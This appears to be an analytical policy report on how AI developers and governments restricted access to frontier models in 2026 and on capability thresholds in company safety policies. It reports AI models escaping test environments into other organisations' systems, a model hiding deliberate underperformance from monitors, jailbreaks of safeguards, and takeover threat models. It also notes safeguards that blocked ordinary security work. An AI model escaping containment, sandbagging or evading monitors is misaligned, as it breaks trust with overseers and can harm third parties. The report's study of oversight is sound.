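The programme for outside users, Project Glasswing, began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The programme's terms allowed participants to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gives the price as $25 per million tokens (text fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produces, but the company promised up to $100 million in free use.

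| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model or its successor |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | About 50 outside organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met security requirements |
| About 9 June | The public, through Fable 5 with safeguards |
| 12 June | No customers of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, after a US government order |
| November | The public through Fable 5.2, and vetted organisations through Mythos 5.2 |

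Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards removed. In April the company had limited who could use the model at all, but from June it mainly limited what each group could use it for.

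The public therefore got a comparable model about nine weeks after the first partners, but without its most dangerous skills. Anthropic later made some of those skills available, letting all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities while still blocking riskier requests. By November, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a hacking benchmark with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for the earlier Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Another of Anthropic's model lines by then had the ability that had justified a separate programme in April, and safeguards had become the main barrier to misusing it.

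### Testing by invitation

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, who tested its hacking skills and examined whether it might help with weapons or escape human control. Before releasing Fable 5, the company worked with the US government, the UK institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. Anthropic did not need either government's approval for the release. In the United States, companies can choose whether to offer models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

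On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set up a more formal process. It directs officials to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer can ask for a decision while a model is in development, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

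This uses a capability threshold to select the models and the planned date of release to partners to determine when the government gets access. Under the text, the 30 days are counted back from the partners' access, which usually comes before public release. Press accounts often describe them as the 30 days before public release.

If the process had existed in time for Mythos Preview, a 30-day review before 7 April would have begun on 8 March, when Anthropic's staff had been using the model for 12 days. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and the White House postponed its first signing ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness. A 90-day review that began on the first day of internal use would have kept the model from partners until 25 May. Officials would have had much more time,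 but the partners would have lost seven weeks of repairs.

The details of the process are hard to judge from outside. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump in September to publish the framework that officials had designed under the order. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. The reason for keeping the rules on access and confidentiality secret is less clear.

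### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the US government required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Fable 5 had been public for three days, according to Burns's *US export control directive forces Anthropic to disable Fable 5*.

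The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic also argued that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop almost every new release. By 1 July the government was preparing to lift the controls.

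Anthropic was defending its own product, but its general point is sound. If the test is whether anyone can ever get past the safeguards, every current model fails, and the result does little to identify the dangerous ones. A useful test would measure how much harm a jailbreak allows and how hard it is to find. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

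### The White House Accord

The next agreement covered more of a model's life. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks for four layers of checks:

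- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports

The controls should cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, and should stop models from breaking into systems unintentionally. This last point came after Anthropic reported four accidents in which Claude models got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had reported similar incidents.

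The Accord contained no dates until the companies met officials on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

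Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no legal duty, so a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps worse relations with the White House.

| Measure | When it takes effect | What triggers it | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK government testing | Before release, sometimes again later | The company offers a model | Yes |
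| June executive order | Up to 30 days before partners get access | A classified level of hacking ability | Yes |
| Order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Three days after Fable 5's launch | An official decision about named models | No |
| White House Accord | During training and deployment | A company's signature | Yes |

All three measures that can begin before release are voluntary, and the compulsory one came after release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, mentions that the government restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the government may have intervened earlier with that model.

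### Should approval be compulsory?

Third Way, a US think tank, wants the government to vet the most powerful models before the public can use them. Its memo, *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), compares these models to cars, medicines and nuclear technology. A model that failed would stay off the market, though officials could reverse the decision later. CAISI could do the vetting, or the government could license private auditors.

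The suspension of Fable 5 is Sexton's best example. Government testers had examined the model before launch, but another company later reported a jailbreak to officials who had not taken part in those tests, and those officials acted within days. The administration later lifted the controls and never explained what had changed. More testing would not have fixed this, because the government had not issued a formal decision before launch, with published reasons, that officials would have needed new evidence to overturn.

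Vetting would have had less effect on Mythos Preview itself, because Anthropic had already decided not to release it to the public. It would matter more for a company that built an equally capable model and wanted to sell it immediately, which is also where a voluntary system is weakest.

Reviewing models quickly enough is a practical problem. Anthropic produced four models in its strongest line, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, in less than eight months between April and November. A 30-day review of each would have taken four months in total, for just one company's models. Sexton says CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing and proposes at least $100 million a year. Private auditors might be faster, but they would have a reason to be lenient because the companies they audit would pay them. The Accord's auditors will have the same conflict of interest.

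### Does delay leave the worst danger untouched?

*Beware delaying public deployment* appeared about two months before Sexton's memo and argues against policies of this kind. Its main concern, like that of Stix and colleagues, is that AI research inside a company could let AI systems, or a few people who control them, seize power. A model built through such research may cause the catastrophe only after release, but the earlier model that helped to build it has already shaped its goals. By the time anyone tests the new model for release, it may be able to hide its intentions or outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it.

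Delaying public release doesn't interrupt this process. It also leaves outsiders knowing less about what the newest models can do, while only a small group inside the company can use them. The essay therefore recommends delaying release only if the company also slows development and internal use. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

The Mythos record supports the concern about internal use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) puts the overall risk of harmful independent action by the model at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The assessment left out dangers from use by outsiders because the model was not on general sale, so the remaining risk came mainly from Anthropic's own use. The company also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider them serious for this model, but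 said the same standard of care would be inadequate for more capable ones. Outsiders learned this only after Anthropic had used the model internally for six weeks.

The evidence for immediate public release is weaker. Selling the model in February would have shown more people what it could do, but Anthropic's staff would still have been using it with the same flawed monitoring. The company also told the public a great deal in April by publishing test results without giving everyone access. The essay points out that full access teaches outsiders things a report leaves out. Early reports would still close part of the information gap, with much less risk of misuse.

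The essay disagrees with Sexton only in part. Sexton also wants safety evaluations throughout development, and the essay accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also acknowledges a serious drawback of early release, since rivals can use a public model to speed up their own AI research. Both positions allow a check before internal use. Anthropic's 24-hour review was a small version of such a check, but the company set the test and judged the result itself.

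### Time to repair software

Defenders of staged access argue that it matters who finds a flaw in a web browser first, because the flaw is equally useful to the browser's maker and to a criminal. If the makers get the model early, they can fix the flaw before criminals have a comparable tool.

Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This is strong evidence that they used the time to search, but the announcement doesn't give a figure for how many flaws were fixed. It describes checking, reporting and fixing them as the new bottleneck. An attacker with a good enough model could still find and exploit an unfixed flaw, and a list of unfixed flaws would be very useful to a thief.

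Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models, some perhaps without safeguards, within six to twelve months of June 2026, so the head start could have ended as early as December. If the 10,000 flaws were spread evenly among the first 50 partners, each would have had 200 to fix, or about six a week from 7 April to early December. A large technology company can probably manage that, but a few volunteers who maintain a free program may not be able to. The partners were also still finding more flaws.

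A public release would have given many more defenders access. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need such tools, and the roughly 200 partners are a tiny fraction of that number. However, many of those organisations run the same few operating systems and browsers, so one repair can protect millions of users once they install it. A public release would also have let more people search for flaws, including attackers, while doing little about the shortage of people to repair them. A delay of a few months therefore seems justified for hacking ability. The case for delay would be weaker for a skill that society can't use the extra time to defend against.

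### The five tests

Staged access protects well against misuse by the public, as long as the safeguards on the public version hold. It doesn't protect against risks from internal use, theft or a similar model from another company. The June order covers even less, because its threshold is based only on hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

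In April, nearly everyone who wanted a better programming assistant had to go without because a few people might have used it for attacks. Fable 5 reduced this excess restriction by blocking certain kinds of work instead of excluding customers. Many users still complained that its safeguards blocked too much, presumably including some ordinary security work.

A company can avoid the order and the Accord by refusing to take part. Even a company that takes part can avoid the order's 30-day review by keeping a model internal, as with the laws that begin at release. Making the process compulsory would stop companies from refusing, but it still wouldn't cover models kept internal.

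Outsiders knew about Anthropic's decision because the company announced it and published its reasons. They can't tell whether a model has reached the order's threshold, which is classified. Under the Accord, they may learn that a company has hired an auditor but not what the auditor found.

The order's 30 days give useful time to guard against misuse by outsiders, but no time before internal use begins. The Accord's controls should start during training, early enough to prevent harm inside the company as well. Anthropic describes only one extra check of this kind before widespread internal use of Mythos Preview, and it lasted one day.

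## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of what the model could do, although the company's written policy did not require this. Such policies, usually called frontier safety policies, are the clearest examples of capability triggers in AI. A company names a dangerous ability in advance and promises specific safeguards for any model that has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

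Even a capability threshold involves a choice about timing. The company has to decide whether the safeguards must be ready during training, when its staff start using the model, or when the model goes on sale.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

A company first names a harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, and then decides what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the company's highest level for cybersecurity, "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

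Next, the company tests its models for that ability, using automated benchmarks and expert judgement. A model that reaches the level must have certain safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, tighter protection of the weights or limits on who may use it.

No company can test constantly, and safeguards take time to build. A careful company therefore acts at an alert level some way below the dangerous one:

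alert level = dangerous level − monthly progress × (months between tests + months needed to build safeguards)

As an invented example, suppose a score of 100 is dangerous, scores rise by 5 points a month, the company tests every three months, and it needs two months to build safeguards. The alert level then has to be 75. A model that scores just under 75 passes, but its successor reaches 90 by the next test and 100 by the time the safeguards are ready. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the alert level has to fall to 50. A company that chose its alert level when progress was slower may get too little warning, even if it was right about which score is dangerous.

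### When the safeguards fall due

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". The company may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

This version dates from April 2025. The original had four levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, argues that the lower two helped people think about how dangerous different models were. But OpenAI could release Medium-risk models anyway, so those levels had little practical effect. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026 but still used it to rate a model in September.

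Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Before externally launching a model that reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. With version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research. The April 2026 update added "tracked capability levels" in some fields. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes that addition but considers the new governance section thin, because the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

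Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Its first policy, from September 2023, assigned models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model past a threshold needed stronger safeguards before the company could store or deploy it. The storage requirement set a very early deadline, because a company stores a model as soon as the model exists.

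Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise to pause and separated the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company makes its case for how dangerous its models are, and sets rules for outside review of those reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August also covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment.

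| Company | Level | When safeguards or reviews fall due |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | During development, and again before release |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels for misuse | Before external launch |
| Google DeepMind | Advanced levels for AI research | Before large-scale internal use, and before external launch |
| Anthropic, version 2 | ASL-3 | Before storing or deploying the model |
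| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Thresholds for AI research, weapons and other risks | Review before internal use, and periodic Risk Reports |

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much these deadlines matter. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so its main rule required safeguards only before deployment. The company later tested the safeguards that were on its public products at the time and found that they would probably have prevented the incident. It had switched them off for an internal test, where its main rule for High models did not require them.

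### What the Critical rating required

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability. From that day, without waiting for proof, it monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, such as running code. Until then, the monitoring rule for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol had covered only evaluations and reinforcement learning, a late form of training.

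OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the other changes. Work involving Astra required the strictest isolation from the internet and from other internal systems. If a monitor detected a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under that rule, the staff who received the June alert before the Hugging Face break-in would have had much less freedom to let the test continue. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

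OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so it's hard to tell how much the threshold alone would have achieved. Companies may find it easier to follow an expensive rule just after an accident.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 flaws that software makers had disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

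OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, after deciding that its safeguards were good enough. It had trained the model to refuse more dangerous requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get past these refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. Further filters and monitoring were meant to catch what the model let through. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use them.

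Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. That may have been enough time, since OpenAI had been building safeguards for earlier models, but the company decided what counted as enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already objected that it left the necessary level of assurance unclear.

### A test by the UK government

The best outside evidence for the rating came three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how the two models performed on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no route planted by its designers for models to find, and its security was much stronger. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin,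 2026), the institute spent five months building and securing the network with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier networks. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both.

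The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore don't show that a member of the public could use Astra to break into a company.

Turning off the safeguards was the right choice for a capability test. The threshold is based on what the model can do, and the company needs to know that before it can decide how strong the safeguards should be. Someone who stole the weights could also try to remove the safeguards. The lack of defenders in the test is a more serious limitation, because a security team might notice an intruder during an attack that takes 15 hours.

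The result fits the part of OpenAI's definition about attacks on well-protected targets better than the part about unknown flaws in many real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives mixed evidence on the second part. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for Sol, but none in the most difficult category. A model needs to meet only one part of the definition. Even if someone disputes that the model met either part, OpenAI was right to apply the safeguards while it was unsure, because a month of extra work does much less harm than a serious attack.

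According to Constantin, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the second week of November, shortly before its launch, and published the results about two weeks after the launch. Outsiders therefore had no independent test results for the model when it went on sale.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner and leave less time to build safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for this acceleration is met if the company either observes it or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

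An outside reviewer, METR (2026), had concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and its wording, and because people have difficulty judging how much AI helps them. METR also pointed out that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it.

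Anthropic changed the threshold before its next report, in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just under two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

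METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared five days before the securities filing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

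These figures allow a rough estimate of what AI contributed. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of the confidence interval. Anthropic could therefore reasonably say that it had not clearly observed a doubling due to AI, and METR could reasonably disagree about whether the threshold had already applied. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

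Expected progress is a sensible trigger for an early warning, because waiting for proof could use up the time the warning was supposed to provide. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result, and a company that wanted to avoid new duties could predict slower progress. The filing is a fairly good place for such a forecast because investors can sue over misleading claims in it, although they may also welcome news that the company's research is speeding up.

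### What a test can miss

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. The testers might have given it too little time or poor tools, or asked for the wrong thing. In Zero Energy, for example, if the institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in fewer than half of its completed runs, because its median time was 42.6 hours. With a five-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would not have succeeded at all, since its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

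What a model can do also depends on how much is spent running it. In April, the AI Security Institute gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt to attack an earlier simulated network, and measured how many of the attack's 32 steps they completed as they used more tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. The average alone doesn't show that the model could sometimes complete every step, which matters because a criminal with enough money can keep trying until one attempt works.

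Testers can also run out of hard tasks. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on trends and information from Anthropic. Tests are most likely to be too easy for the most capable models, for which a reliable upper limit matters most.

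A model might even deliberately do badly on a capability test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from monitors when researchers pushed it to do so. OpenAI has not reported Astra doing this unprompted in its capability tests, and in other evaluations Astra respected safety restrictions more often than Sol. But a company can no longer assume that monitoring a model's written reasoning will reveal a deliberately low score.

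Tests can also overestimate a model's ability. The model may have seen the answers in training, or it may do well on artificial tasks and badly on real ones. Overestimating ability leads to unnecessary safeguards that annoy users, but it is usually less dangerous than underestimating it.

### Who sets the level and who sees the evidence

The companies wrote these thresholds themselves and can rewrite them. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in less than five months. The August report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models approached or reached the highest levels.

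Companies have good reasons to revise their policies as they learn more. Much of OpenAI's text dated from 2023, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown that some of its assumptions about internal testing were wrong. But a company has the strongest motive to weaken a threshold just when its next product is about to cross it. In Schauer's terms, a threshold that the company changes whenever it becomes inconvenient is only a rule of thumb. Publishing the old and new wording side by side, as Anthropic does for some versions, helps outsiders see whether a company changed a threshold because of what it had learned or because the threshold was inconvenient.

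The people who apply a policy can also change. Constantin (2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (*OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says the team remains.

Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative in its November assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since a report that helped every company speed up its research could increase the danger it was meant to measure. Even so, the public has to rely on METR's judgement because it cannot check the redacted evidence.

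METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined the claim that, as of July, Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

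An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker with every new model. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, the argument will stop working sooner, and the company will need good evidence about alignment and monitoring by then.

### The same ability in different hands

A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may both ask a model to find flaws in the same software. A capability threshold applies equally to both, because it depends on the model rather than the user. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate defensive work. The company also warned that its monitors might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

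OpenAI responded by varying the safeguards by user. A small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, followed by more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Accounts that seemed risky would face stricter refusals. The threshold then determines only whether a model needs safeguards, while something closer to a factor test determines what each customer may do. This is sensible, but it depends on the company recognising a criminal who claims to be a security researcher. It also favours large organisations that can easily prove who they are.

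### Audits and risk estimates

Outside auditors could address several of these problems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the November assessment, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of the company's models. The reviewers in October had worked only from the internal risk report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication of their review, though it redacted nothing. In November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

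These are improvements, and the auditors due under the White House Accord could bring similar checks to other companies. But METR could not make Anthropic accept its view of the threshold. An audit would be more effective if the company agreed beforehand to apply the safeguards whenever the auditor thought a threshold had probably been crossed. Government testing is also useful because the company does not control what the testers publish about it.

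Another reply is to set the thresholds with the help of risk estimates, as Koessler and colleagues advise. An invented example shows how. Suppose a company accepts an added chance of one in 1,000 each year that its model leads to a successful major attack, and expects 20 groups a year to use the model in an attempt. For small probabilities:

acceptable increase in success per attempt = acceptable yearly risk ÷ attempts per year

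The limit on each group's extra chance of success is 0.001 ÷ 20, or one in 20,000. The company would then have to find the level of ability at which the model, taking its safeguards into account, reaches that limit. If the company expected 200 groups instead, the limit would fall to one in 200,000.

A company using this method has to state its assumptions, so critics can challenge the number of attackers it assumes or the amount of risk it accepts. The method also shows why a model may need different thresholds inside the company and after release, since far fewer people could misuse it internally. The danger from the model's own actions would need a separate estimate. The result is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, so it can inform the choice of a threshold but should not be the only basis for it.

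OpenAI has moved towards stage-based rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A company can apply some protection at every stage without first proving that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, then use capability thresholds to decide how much more protection the model needs.

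### The five tests

Capability thresholds can cover theft, misuse by staff and damage by the model itself, as well as public misuse, if the safeguards are required early enough. They provide weaker coverage for abilities that nobody listed and for models just below a threshold. None of the models that broke into Hugging Face had a Critical rating. One company's policy also doesn't bind its competitors. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by 6 to 10 months in 2025. It later measured a smaller gap but warned that this might not hold for the newest advances.

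If every user of a powerful model counts as a case, a capability threshold covers many cases unnecessarily, because most users want help with ordinary work. Varying the safeguards by user reduces this excess. The excess matters less for duties inside the company, such as isolation and monitoring, because the burden falls on the developer.

A Critical rating applies even if a company keeps its model internal, which is a major advantage over laws that take effect only at release. But a company can still avoid a threshold by testing less thoroughly, interpreting the results generously or changing the policy. Splitting a model's work among several weaker models might also keep each one below the threshold.

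Outsiders learn a model's rating when the company announces it, but they usually can't tell whether an unannounced model deserves one. Tests by the UK institute help with released models and those that companies choose to share. For AI research, the evidence is mostly internal. Even after METR's long visit, the public got a conclusion but little of the data behind it.

A company's lead time depends on how cautiously it applies its threshold. A test can find an ability only after the model has acquired it, which is too late to protect the training run that produced the ability. A company that looks for the danger early enough can gain time by acting before a test confirms it. OpenAI gained some time by acting when it could not rule out the Critical level, and Anthropic's use of expected progress could provide more.
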